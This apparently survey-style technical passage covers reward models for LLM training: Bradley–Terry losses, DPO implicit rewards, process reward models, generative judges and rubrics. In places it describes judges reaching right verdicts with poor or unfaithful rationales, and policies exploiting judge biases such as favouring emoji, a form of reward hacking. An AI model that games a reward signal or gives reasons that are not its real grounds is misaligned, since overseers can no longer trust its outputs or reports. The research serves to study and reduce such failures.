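Sun and colleagues reply that a reward model mainly needs to rank responses correctly. Any increasing function of the true reward picks the same winner from a set of candidates, even if it predicts the wrong preference probabilities. They therefore propose a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier with every chosen response labeled 1 and every rejected response labeled 0, ignoring the pairing. The classifier's raw score, before conversion to a probability, serves as the reward. Across more than 12,000 runs with simulated annotators, the classifiers generally picked better responses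 from 500 samples than Bradley–Terry models did, but Bradley–Terry models were better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

This is a good reply to worries about the exact shape of the curve, but it doesn't address disagreement among annotators. The simulated annotators took their preferences from a single reward model, so the data had one true scale and no groups with opposing tastes.

Ranking responses in the right order is not always enough, because the size of the differences between rewards also affects the optimal policy. In the earlier example, the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1 and rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the optimal policy produces A 73% of the time. Rewards of 10, 0 and 0 give the same order, but the optimal policy then produces A more than 99.9% of the time.

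Reward modelling also has far fewer comparisons per item than most uses of Bradley–Terry. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 1.7 million comparisons rank 130 language models and each model takes part in more than 26,000. In reward model training, a response typically appears in only one comparison. No method could estimate its reward from that comparison alone, so the network has to rely on features that the response shares with others. Sun and colleagues prove that rewards learned this way converge to the true ones, up to a constant, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward.

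### Better pairs instead of a better loss

Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss for Skywork-Reward-V2 and focused on the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after curation. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the curated pairs.

People first checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. A reward model was trained on the resulting data, and the software searched for new pairs similar to those the model got wrong. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs. The remaining tens of millions were checked automatically by comparing their original labels with the outputs of reward models and, where these disagreed, of language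 models.

| Model | Parameters | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open reward model in the comparison | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 85.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 8 billion | 88.6 |

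The last model in the table also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. This helped, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards.

The developers took these measurements themselves, comparing their models with others available in mid-2025. The best Skywork model still trailed on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, where it scored 83.4 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest effort setting. The choice of base model also made a large difference. Two 8-billion-parameter models built on different base models and trained on the same 26 million pairs finished 6.5 points apart.

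The ablations give better evidence for curation than the leaderboard does. Training on another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model, while a preliminary training run on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best 70-billion-parameter model. Human annotation helped most when annotators had guidance and tools. From a baseline average of 71.0, it added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, 1.1 when they also had notes on the task and the qualities to look for, and 3.2 under the full protocol with outside tools. Curation by language models without human examples added 0.1.

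Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared reward models built on Gemma-2-27B and found that every version with a modified loss did worse on average than the original. Sun and colleagues' classifiers succeeded in a different setting, as small models running on fixed embeddings with simulated labels, so the two results are compatible. The Gemma comparison suggests that better labels improve full-sized reward models more dependably than a new loss does.

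### The reward inside a DPO policy

The implicit reward comes from solving the KL-penalised training objective. For one prompt x, the objective is

Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

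r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. The equation for r therefore recovers the reward from its optimal policy.

The three-response example confirms this. With β = 1 and rewards of 1, 0 and 0, Z is 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.859, and log Z is 0.62. The optimal policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108. Their log-ratios to the reference policy are 0.38, −0.62 and −0.62. Adding log Z to each gives the original rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

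Z(x) would be hopeless to compute for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But β · log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is another constant that cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x) ) − β · log( π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x) ) )

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this mapping between policies and rewards, which lets developers train a policy on preferences with a classification loss instead of reinforcement learning.

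Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratios are +4 for A and −6 for B. The trained policy is about 55 times more likely than the reference policy to write exactly A, and about 400 times less likely to write exactly B. The implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.6, with a difference of 1.0. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. Log-ratios of −2 and −12 would give the same loss, so DPO can reduce its loss while making both responses less likely.

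Work on user behaviour uses "implicit" in an unrelated sense. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train an explicit scoring network on actions such as clicks and copies. This feedback is implicit because users never state a preference.

### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well the method generalizes to unfamiliar inputs, though its early results for DPO policies were encouraging. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested the rewards rather than the policies. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models, using one preference dataset at a time, and tested them on that dataset and five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar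 data, practically a tie, and in more than 90% on unfamiliar data. The margins were modest, however, and they report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most across five kinds of shift.

Small margins can still affect training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, using a reward model to choose the preferred responses for each round. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

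To give good solutions a high reward, an implicit reward model must make them more probable, and writing a good solution is often harder than recognising one. Razin and colleagues show that this difficulty does not explain why implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones. An implicit reward model can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ while raising the probability of a correct response by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still almost never find it.

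They checked this on a task where finding an answer is much harder than checking one. The models had to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward model recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but couldn't produce any correct cycles.

One proposed explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. When an explicit model trains on a pair, the update raises the reward of any response whose hidden representation is closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Paraphrases of the chosen response tend to have similar representations, so their rewards tend to rise too. In an implicit model, raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1.

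Suppose the chosen response is the single word "correct", and the model gives "correct" and "right" a probability of 0.4 each and a third word 0.2. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, which holds the backbone fixed, the update changes a word's reward in proportion to a coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if the word matches the chosen one and 0 otherwise, minus the probabilities of the two words, plus the overlap between the two probability distributions, here 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. For "correct", this gives 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.56. For "right", it gives 0 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.36 = −0.44, so training on "correct" lowers the reward of its synonym.

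Razin and colleagues produced the same effect in a simple experiment. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, using four phrasings of each. Both kinds of model ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

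The results on ordinary preference data are less one-sided. The table gives average accuracy over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
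| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. When a model trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, the implicit version was ten points better, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Results on familiar data also differ between the two studies, since Lin and colleagues found a tie and Razin and colleagues found a ten-point gap for chat. The evidence better supports the claim that implicit rewards are fragile when familiar content is reworded than the claim that they generalise worse, which is too broad. That fragility is a serious weakness in a scorer for a policy whose wording changes as it trains.

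### Step rewards from outcome labels

The dependence on individual tokens makes it possible to score each step of a response separately. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and adding up the terms for one step gives that step's score. ImplicitPRM, the model from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), scores steps this way without step labels.

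Solutions A and B are identical until their last line. Both networks therefore give the shared steps the same probabilities in each solution, and the entire difference between log-ratios of +4 and −6 must come from the end. One possible division, with β = 0.1, is this:

| Step | Log-ratio in A | Reward in A | Log-ratio in B | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | +1.5 | 0.15 | +1.5 | 0.15 |
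| Notebooks | +1.0 | 0.10 | +1.0 | 0.10 |
| Total | +0.5 | 0.05 | +0.5 | 0.05 |
| Change | +1.0 | 0.10 | −9.0 | −0.90 |
| Complete solution | +4.0 | 0.40 | −6.0 | −0.60 |

The step scores locate B's error correctly, although the training labels only need to mark A as right and B as wrong. Training doesn't require pairs either. A logistic function can convert the implicit reward into a probability of correctness, 0.599 for A and 0.354 for B, and a cross-entropy loss can compare each probability with its label. Among the training losses in the paper, this one gave an especially good balance between accuracy and development cost.

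Splitting a sum into parts doesn't by itself make the parts meaningful. The justification comes from looking at the reward accumulated up to some point in the response. Call this q, and let E stand for the average over all the ways in which the reference policy might complete the response from there. Then

q = β · log E[ exp( r/β ) ]

where r is the implicit reward of the complete response. To see why, note that exp(r/β) is the ratio of the complete response's probabilities under the two policies. That ratio is the ratio for the part already written times the ratio for the rest. Averaging the ratio for the rest over the reference policy's completions cancels the reference probabilities and leaves the sum of the trained policy's probabilities, which is 1. Only the ratio for the part already written remains, and β times its logarithm is q.

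So q is a kind of average of the final reward over possible completions, weighted towards the best ones. A step's reward is the change it makes in q. ImplicitPRM therefore estimates value, not local correctness, so even a perfectly trained version could reward the second false step in solution C. The identity also holds for any pair of policies, however badly trained, and if the model scores a complete solution wrongly, its step rewards will add up to the same wrong score.

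On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the implicit process reward models outperformed the paper's baselines. More training problems and more responses per problem both helped, the responses more so, but the problems had to be relevant to the final task. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. Those labels are also value estimates based on checking final answers, so they may have added little information to the outcome labels.

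## Generative reward models and rubrics

ImplicitPRM's step scores can show that solution B goes wrong in its last line, but they don't explain the mistake. A generative reward model writes out the mistake ("50 − 22 is 28, not 38") before it gives a verdict. Reinforcement learning still requires a number for each response, as does best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers can get that number from the text in several ways.

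### From a written judgement to a score

The easiest generative reward model to build is an existing language model prompted to grade responses, with no further training. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. The prompt contains the user's question, one or more responses, grading instructions and sometimes a reference solution. The judge writes comments and ends with a line in a fixed format, such as a score out of five or the letter of the better response, which software then finds in the text. Wu notes that the comments can also suggest how to improve the response.

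A mark out of five takes only five values, so many responses to the same prompt will tie. The marks also depend on how good the judge is. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro with smaller Gemma models that they had trained to check solutions. The prompted judge picked out correct solutions less often than the Gemma models, even though it checked each solution 32 times and took the majority verdict. Gemini 1.0 Pro is long out of date, and Liu and colleagues find that a prompted judge's accuracy is closely related to the underlying model's skill at mathematics and code, so the result could well be different with a current judge.

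The probability of a verdict token gives a finer score than the verdict alone. If the prompt ends with "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", raw scores of 2.2 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a reward of 0.88, while raw scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give 0.73. The verdict would be "Yes" in both cases.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained two versions of this design. The direct verifier predicts the verdict token immediately, so it is effectively a scalar model, and it performed about as well as one or slightly better. GenRM-CoT first writes a step-by-step check (a chain of thought), so the probability of "Yes" depends on both the solution and the check.

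However, writing out the check first can make the score less informative. *RRC* reports that verdict probabilities often collapse after written reasoning. Once the model has concluded that a response is bad, it gives "Yes" a probability near zero, so a poor response becomes hard to tell from a terrible one. The probability also measures the model's confidence, not the response's quality. A judge can be certain that one poem is slightly worse than another. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) avoids the collapse by omitting written rationales. Its verifier is given a reference answer, and the verifier's confidence in its verdict serves as the reward.

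Critique-out-Loud, a semi-scalar design from 2024, writes a critique and then computes the score with a separate output layer, as Liu and colleagues describe it. This layer works like the linear head of a scalar model, except that the hidden representation it multiplies also encodes the critique. The score can take any value because it isn't read from a verdict word. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues object that the model learns from critiques that were written by a much more capable model and that nobody filtered for correctness. They expect this training to produce poor checks on reasoning tasks.

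### Several critiques of one solution

Sampling is random, so the same model can write different critiques of one response. GenRM-CoT writes K of them and averages the results:

r = (1/K) · Σ p_i(Yes)

where p_i(Yes) is the probability of "Yes" after critique i. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues use K = 32 and call this majority voting, though it is a mean. Here are three invented critiques of solution C, which gets two products wrong and still arrives at the right change.

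| Critique of solution C | Raw scores for "Yes" and "No" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "4 × 3 is 12, not 14, so the solution is wrong." | 0.1, 3.1 | 0.05 |
| "She spends 12 + 10 = 22, which leaves 28. The answer is right." | 2.2, 0.2 | 0.88 |
| "Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel and 28 is right." | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.73 |

The mean is 0.55, and a majority vote would give "Yes". Every sum in the critiques is right, so a score this close to one half doesn't reflect doubt about the arithmetic. The critiques differ because "Is the answer correct?" is a bad question to ask about C. If the prompt asked whether the working is correct, the last critique would have to end in "No".

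Voting helps when the critiques make different mistakes. If each has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, so voting hurts. Errors in critiques from one model are unlikely to be fully independent, because the critiques share whatever that model has failed to learn.

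When a judge compares two responses at a time, its verdicts must be converted into numerical rewards. *RRC* has the judge compare the responses that a policy samples for one prompt and rewards each response in proportion to its wins. If A beats B and C, and C beats B, then A gets 2, C gets 1 and B gets 0, multiplied by a constant. *RRC* repeats each comparison and uses the majority verdict.

The verdicts can still form a cycle. Suppose A beats B by five votes to none, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. The method looks for the ranking that overrules the fewest votes, so here it discards C's narrow win over A and ranks them A, B, C. Policies trained on these rewards scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, compared with 35.8% for policies trained on verdict probabilities. *RRC* also argues that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another,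 but this is only loosely true. With two responses, for example, the count is always 1 to 0, however large or small the gap between them.

### Training on written checks

Generative Verifiers uses the same training objective as ordinary language modelling, which is to predict the next token. The difficulty lies in getting enough good checks to imitate. For grade-school mathematics, the researchers made them in four steps:

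1. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote solutions to GSM8K problems, and the answer key marked each one right or wrong.
2. The same model wrote a check of each solution. For this step only, its prompt included a reference solution that reached the correct answer.
3. The researchers discarded every check whose verdict disagreed with the mark.
4. They fine-tuned Gemma models to write the remaining checks, each followed by "Yes" or "No", from the problem and the solution alone.

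The filter in step 3 is weak by itself because a model that guesses gets the right verdict half the time. The reference solution makes it easier for the model to find the actual error, and verifiers trained on checks written with a reference solution did significantly better. Verifiers trained on several checks of each solution also did significantly better, perhaps because errors in single checks matter less.

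The answer key marks Solution C right even though it contains the error "4 × 3 = 14". This procedure therefore discards a check that spots the error and ends in "No", but keeps one that misses it and ends in "Yes" in the training set.

The full training loss adds a term for writing correct solutions:

loss = loss on checks + λ · loss on correct solutions

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Practice at solving problems made the verifiers better at checking, although too much of it had the opposite effect. Practice at checking also improved the solutions that the models wrote.

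In 2024, using a 9-billion-parameter verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, whose competition problems are much harder than anything in the verifier's training data, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%. Extra critiques improved accuracy at all three verifier sizes (2, 7 and 9 billion parameters). Averaging two sampled critiques beat using a single critique written without random sampling, and accuracy kept rising as more were added.

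Two examples show the effect of averaging scores over many critiques. One GSM8K solution treats $10 as the combined price of two streaming services, when the problem says $10 each. A scalar verifier gave this incorrect solution 0.999, while the mean score over 32 critiques was 0.0015. Another solution, to a competition algebra problem, makes an error in simplifying a fraction. Its mean score was 0.438, just low enough to classify it as incorrect at a threshold of one half, so many of the 32 critiques must have missed the error.

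### Rewarding the right verdict

A generative reward model can be trained by reinforcement learning without the written judgements that imitation requires. Training needs only the correct verdict for each pair of responses, which any preference dataset supplies. The reward model is the policy in this setup. It writes several judgements of the same pair, and a program compares each verdict with the recorded preference.

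Most of these models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each output with others for the same prompt. Suppose a model judges one pair four times and gets three verdicts right. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. Subtracting the mean gives 0.25 for each right judgement and −0.75 for the wrong one, so the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the right judgements and lowers it for those in the wrong one. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group. If all four verdicts are right or all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

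Three models from 2025 work broadly in this way. One of them, DeepSeek-GRM, uses self-principled critique tuning. For each prompt, the model writes its own principles (for a summary, perhaps accuracy and brevity), then a critique that applies them, then the scores. Liu and colleagues train it in two stages. The first is rejective fine-tuning, in which the model imitates only its own samples that pass a filter, and the second is GRPO.

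DeepSeek-GRM's developers claim that its judgements improve with more sampling. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models, describes the system as sampling several sets of principles in parallel, then using a second network, the meta reward model, to score them and filter out the weak ones. Suppose three critiques of solution C give it 3, 4 and 9 out of 10, and the 9 comes from a critique based only on the final answer. The mean is 5.3, but it falls to 3.5 if the second network rejects that critique. Filtering can correct errors that voting leaves in place, but only if the second network can identify a bad critique.

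RM-R1 generates its own criteria and treats judging as a multi-step reasoning task. The Reward Reasoning Model starts from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which had already learned to reason at length before answering. Both use extra computation to reason for longer before the verdict, whereas GenRM-CoT uses it to generate more critiques.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what the training adds by comparing several methods on the same two base models, using accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks.

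| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted judge) | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| GRPO on the verdict | 65.9 | 67.4 |

Reinforcement learning on the verdict raised both models' scores by three or four points, while imitation slightly lowered the smaller model's score. The 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 69.8 on the same benchmarks, but it was trained on different data.

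The verdict provides little information about the quality of the critique that precedes it. A pairwise judge has only two possible answers, so a worthless critique earns the full reward half the time, and GRPO then makes similar critiques more likely. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where there are so many wrong answers that a policy rarely reaches the right one by luck.

### Who writes the criteria

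A rubric limits the judge's freedom to choose its own criteria by fixing them before it compares anything. Teachers and psychometricians used rubrics first, because when graders rely on an overall impression, one striking quality can colour their view of the rest (the halo effect). In a reward model, each criterion becomes a separate question for a judge. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* splits the work into a generator that writes the criteria, a judge that applies them, and a function that combines the verdicts.

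People can write the criteria. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, physicians wrote the rubrics and set the weights. Such rubrics reflect expert knowledge but take a lot of expert time. A language model can also write a rubric for each prompt, either from the prompt alone or by comparing good and bad responses. In DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, the judge writes its own criteria while it scores, so a misunderstanding of the task can affect both the criteria and the verdict.

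Rubric collections vary widely in specificity. WildChecklists has 130,000 generated checklists. At the other extreme, Auto-Rubric condenses a small amount of preference data into 70 general rubrics for use with any prompt. A rubric written for one question can be detailed, but it is rarely useful for another.

### Adding up the items

Suppose a user writes: "My father is 70 and has just started blood-pressure tablets. He feels dizzy when he stands up. What should he do?" This question has no single correct answer to compare responses with, but a rubric for grading them might have four items. The items, weights and verdicts in this example are invented.

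| Item | Weight | Response P | Response Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to ask a doctor or pharmacist about the dizziness | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids telling him to stop the tablets on his own | 3 | No | Yes |
| Advises him to stand up slowly | 2 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | No |

The usual formula is a weighted average, which counts a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, then divides the weighted sum by the total weight. P scores (4 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.7 and Q scores (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7. Few doctors would rate the two equally, since P tells a patient to stop his medication. Other scoring rules give different results.

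| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Weighted average, but zero if the response fails the item on stopping the tablets | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 if the response passes every item, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal weights are common because nobody has to choose them, but here they rank the dangerous response first. A veto handles the safety item correctly. The all-or-nothing rule is so strict that both responses get the same score, so the comparison provides no training signal. Some systems make one item depend on another, for example by scoring the reasoning only if the response passes the factual check.

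A developer can also skip the formula and use implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric at once and gives a single overall score. The 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards* introduced the term and used model-written rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning on medical and scientific questions, with about 20,000 rubrics for each field. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* reports that implicit aggregation did better in its experiments than scoring the items separately. That is plausible, since a judge can treat advice to stop the tablets as more important than plain language even if nobody has chosen good weights. But the developer can no longer see which item lowered the score, or adjust a weight that turns out to be wrong.

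OpenRubrics, also from 2025, takes the same approach with a larger and more varied collection of about 35,600 prompts and rubrics. Its generator compares a better response with a worse one to find criteria that separate them. The developers then trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, called Rubric-RM, to predict the resulting text token by token. Criteria found this way are likely to distinguish between responses, but they can describe an incidental difference in one pair instead of what the user needs.

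### Model-written and human rubrics

The dizziness rubric has no item on warning signs. A response could pass all four items and score a perfect 1 without mentioning that fainting or chest pain calls for urgent help. Training on the rubric would not reward a policy for including the warning. Neither the score nor the judge's explanations of each item would reveal the omission.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of criteria matters. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets, covering chat, code, science, instruction following and safety. They looked for pairs that mislead a superficial judge, such as those where the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses, and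 a senior reviewer merged the two. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items.

Scalar models did no better than guessing, with 50.3% accuracy for ArmoRM and 47.1% for a reward model from the Tulu 3 project. A prompted GPT-4o-mini got 40.2%. Judges that write a rubric and then apply it reached about 58%. When the same judges received the human rubrics instead, accuracy rose by 27 percentage points. The model, the prompt and the sampling settings stayed the same, so the rubrics must account for the difference.

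The researchers chose pairs on which surface features point to the wrong answer, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that a judge is useless on ordinary pairs. The 27-point gap between human and self-written rubrics is better evidence, since both were tested on the same pairs. Extra computation at scoring time did not close the gap. It kept improving the judges that used human rubrics but soon brought little improvement for those that wrote their own. This limits the gains from sampling that the papers on generative reward models report, because sampling more critiques doesn't correct the criteria they are based on.

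RubricBench also compares model-written rubrics with human ones. Suppose the human rubric for the dizziness question has four items, and a model writes five, two of which match human items. Its recall is 2/4, or 0.5. Its "hallucination rate" is 3/5, or 0.6, because three of its items match nothing in the human rubric. The term is harsh, because a human rubric is a reasonable standard but can have gaps, and one of those three items might be the missing one on warning signs.

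*RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by a model without examples share little wording with human ones, and a language-model judge rated their similarity in content as only moderate. Showing the model rubrics from similar questions helped more than showing it a few fixed examples. The versions that did not reason before writing came closest to the human rubrics. Similar wording is a doubtful goal, because two rubrics can use different words and still rank every response the same way. *Rubricon* (2026) instead scores the same responses with a generated rubric and an expert one, and measures how well the two rankings agree.

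### Whether rationales explain verdicts

A written rationale makes a judgement easier to inspect, but a judge can reach the right verdict with a poor rationale. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often a judge's reasons match those people give. They used GPT-5 to split the expert explanations in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, into separate points. A judge then listed its five main reasons, and another language model matched them with the human points, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is the share of human points that the judge recovers.

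In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred response B, mainly because response A omits the name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 counted the characters, identified the missing name and made three of the expert's four points. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for a heading that describes the advertisements as under 100 characters, and made none of the expert's points.

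The highest rationale consistency among 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, was only about 0.4. o3-mini chose the preferred response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The scores hardly changed when a different language model did the matching.

Experts made between three and seven points per example, so a judge that gives five reasons can recover at most 71% of the longest lists. The measure also gives no credit for good reasons that the expert didn't write down. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the reasoning is wrong. The paper calls right verdicts with poor reasons "deceptive alignment", which is misleading because in AI safety the term usually refers to a system that pretends to share its developers' goals. o3-mini's remark about emoji can be explained without any such pretence.

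Rationale consistency fell when training rewarded only the verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a judgement earned nothing if the verdict was wrong or none of its reasons matched the expert's. The score is higher when the matching reasons come earlier. If the expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. The combined reward raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%. Compared with training on the verdict alone, it also raised accuracy by 3 points on RM-Bench, to 87.1%, and by 7 points on JudgeBench, to 82.0%.

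*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the quality of a judge's rationales predicts how well policies trained on its rewards perform, even after controlling for the judge's accuracy. Poor rationales are therefore a practical problem. For example, a judge that favors responses with emoji can rank a fixed set of pairs correctly but misjudge the responses of a policy that has learned to use emoji.

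Human explanations are expensive, so Li and colleagues used them for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. From these, a helper model learned to list the key points that a good critique should cover, and it then did so for the other 48,000 pairs. A critique's score combines coverage with correctness:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points that the critique covers correctly, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. With three covered, one missed and one wrong, q is 6/9, or 0.67. The score counts only if the verdict is right. When every verdict for a pair is wrong, and GRPO would learn nothing, the model tries again with a list of the points it missed but without the correct verdict.

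The resulting 12-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.3 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 for training on the verdict alone. Of its correct verdicts, 17.1% came with an unreliable critique, meaning one that agreed with no more than half of the human critique's core argument. Without the reward for critique quality, the share was 25.8%. GPT-5.5 assessed the agreement, so both percentages depend on its judgement. In a separate test that involved no comparison with human critiques, other language models revised responses using the judges' critiques, and the responses improved most with critiques from the new method.

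Agreement with experts doesn't show that a judge's rationale produced its verdict. The model can base its verdict on the critique it has just written, but also directly on the response it is judging. It might prefer a response for its length even though its critique discusses accuracy. Researchers could test for this by altering the critique, for example changing "exceeds the limit" to "keeps to the limit", and checking whether the verdict changes.

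When a rubric scores each item separately, anyone can check how the items add up to the total. Response P loses 0.3 because it fails the item on stopping the tablets. The judge's reason for failing P on that item is as uncertain as its reason for any other verdict, but the item is narrow enough for a person to check against the response.

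## Outcome and process reward models

A written solution to a mathematics problem can be divided into parts small enough to check one at a time. A process reward model scores these parts, while an outcome reward model scores the whole solution. The two can use the same network and loss function but differ in their labels. Much of the research on process reward models concerns where their labels come from and what they mean.

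### The two losses

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, give the usual loss for an outcome model in mathematics, which is cross-entropy:

loss = −[ y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r) ]

The score r lies between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, so the loss is −log r for a solution labelled right and −log(1 − r) for one labelled wrong. (The formula in the paper omits the minus sign, but without it training wouldn't push the scores towards the labels.) Here are some invented scores for the three solutions to Ana's problem.

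| Solution | Label from the final answer | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.357 |
| C, if the model overlooks the errors | 1 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| C, if the model notices the errors | 1 | 0.1 | 2.303 |

The last row shows the problem with labelling solutions by their final answers. A model that gives C a low score because it contains "4 × 3 = 14" gets by far the largest loss, so training teaches it to overlook such errors. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters by training small outcome models on the same solutions with two sets of labels. One set came from an answer key, and the other came from a large process model that labelled a solution right only if every step passed. Models learned noticeably more from the process model's labels.

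Solution B poses a different problem because its label doesn't show where the error is. Lightman and colleagues train their outcome models to predict the solution's label after every token, so "4 × 3 = 12" has a target of 1 in A and 0 in B. The network has to learn from many such examples which part of B was wrong. On hard problems most solutions contain an error, so one more label of 0 adds little information.

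A process model has a label for each step, and its loss adds up the same expression over the steps:

loss = −Σ_t [ y_t · log r_t + (1 − y_t) · log(1 − r_t) ]

The labels for B are 1, 1, 1 and 0. With scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.03, the loss is about 0.10. For C, only the first step has a label, which is 0, because Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at the first error. This keeps the human work comparable to judging a whole solution without an answer key, which also requires looking for the first mistake.

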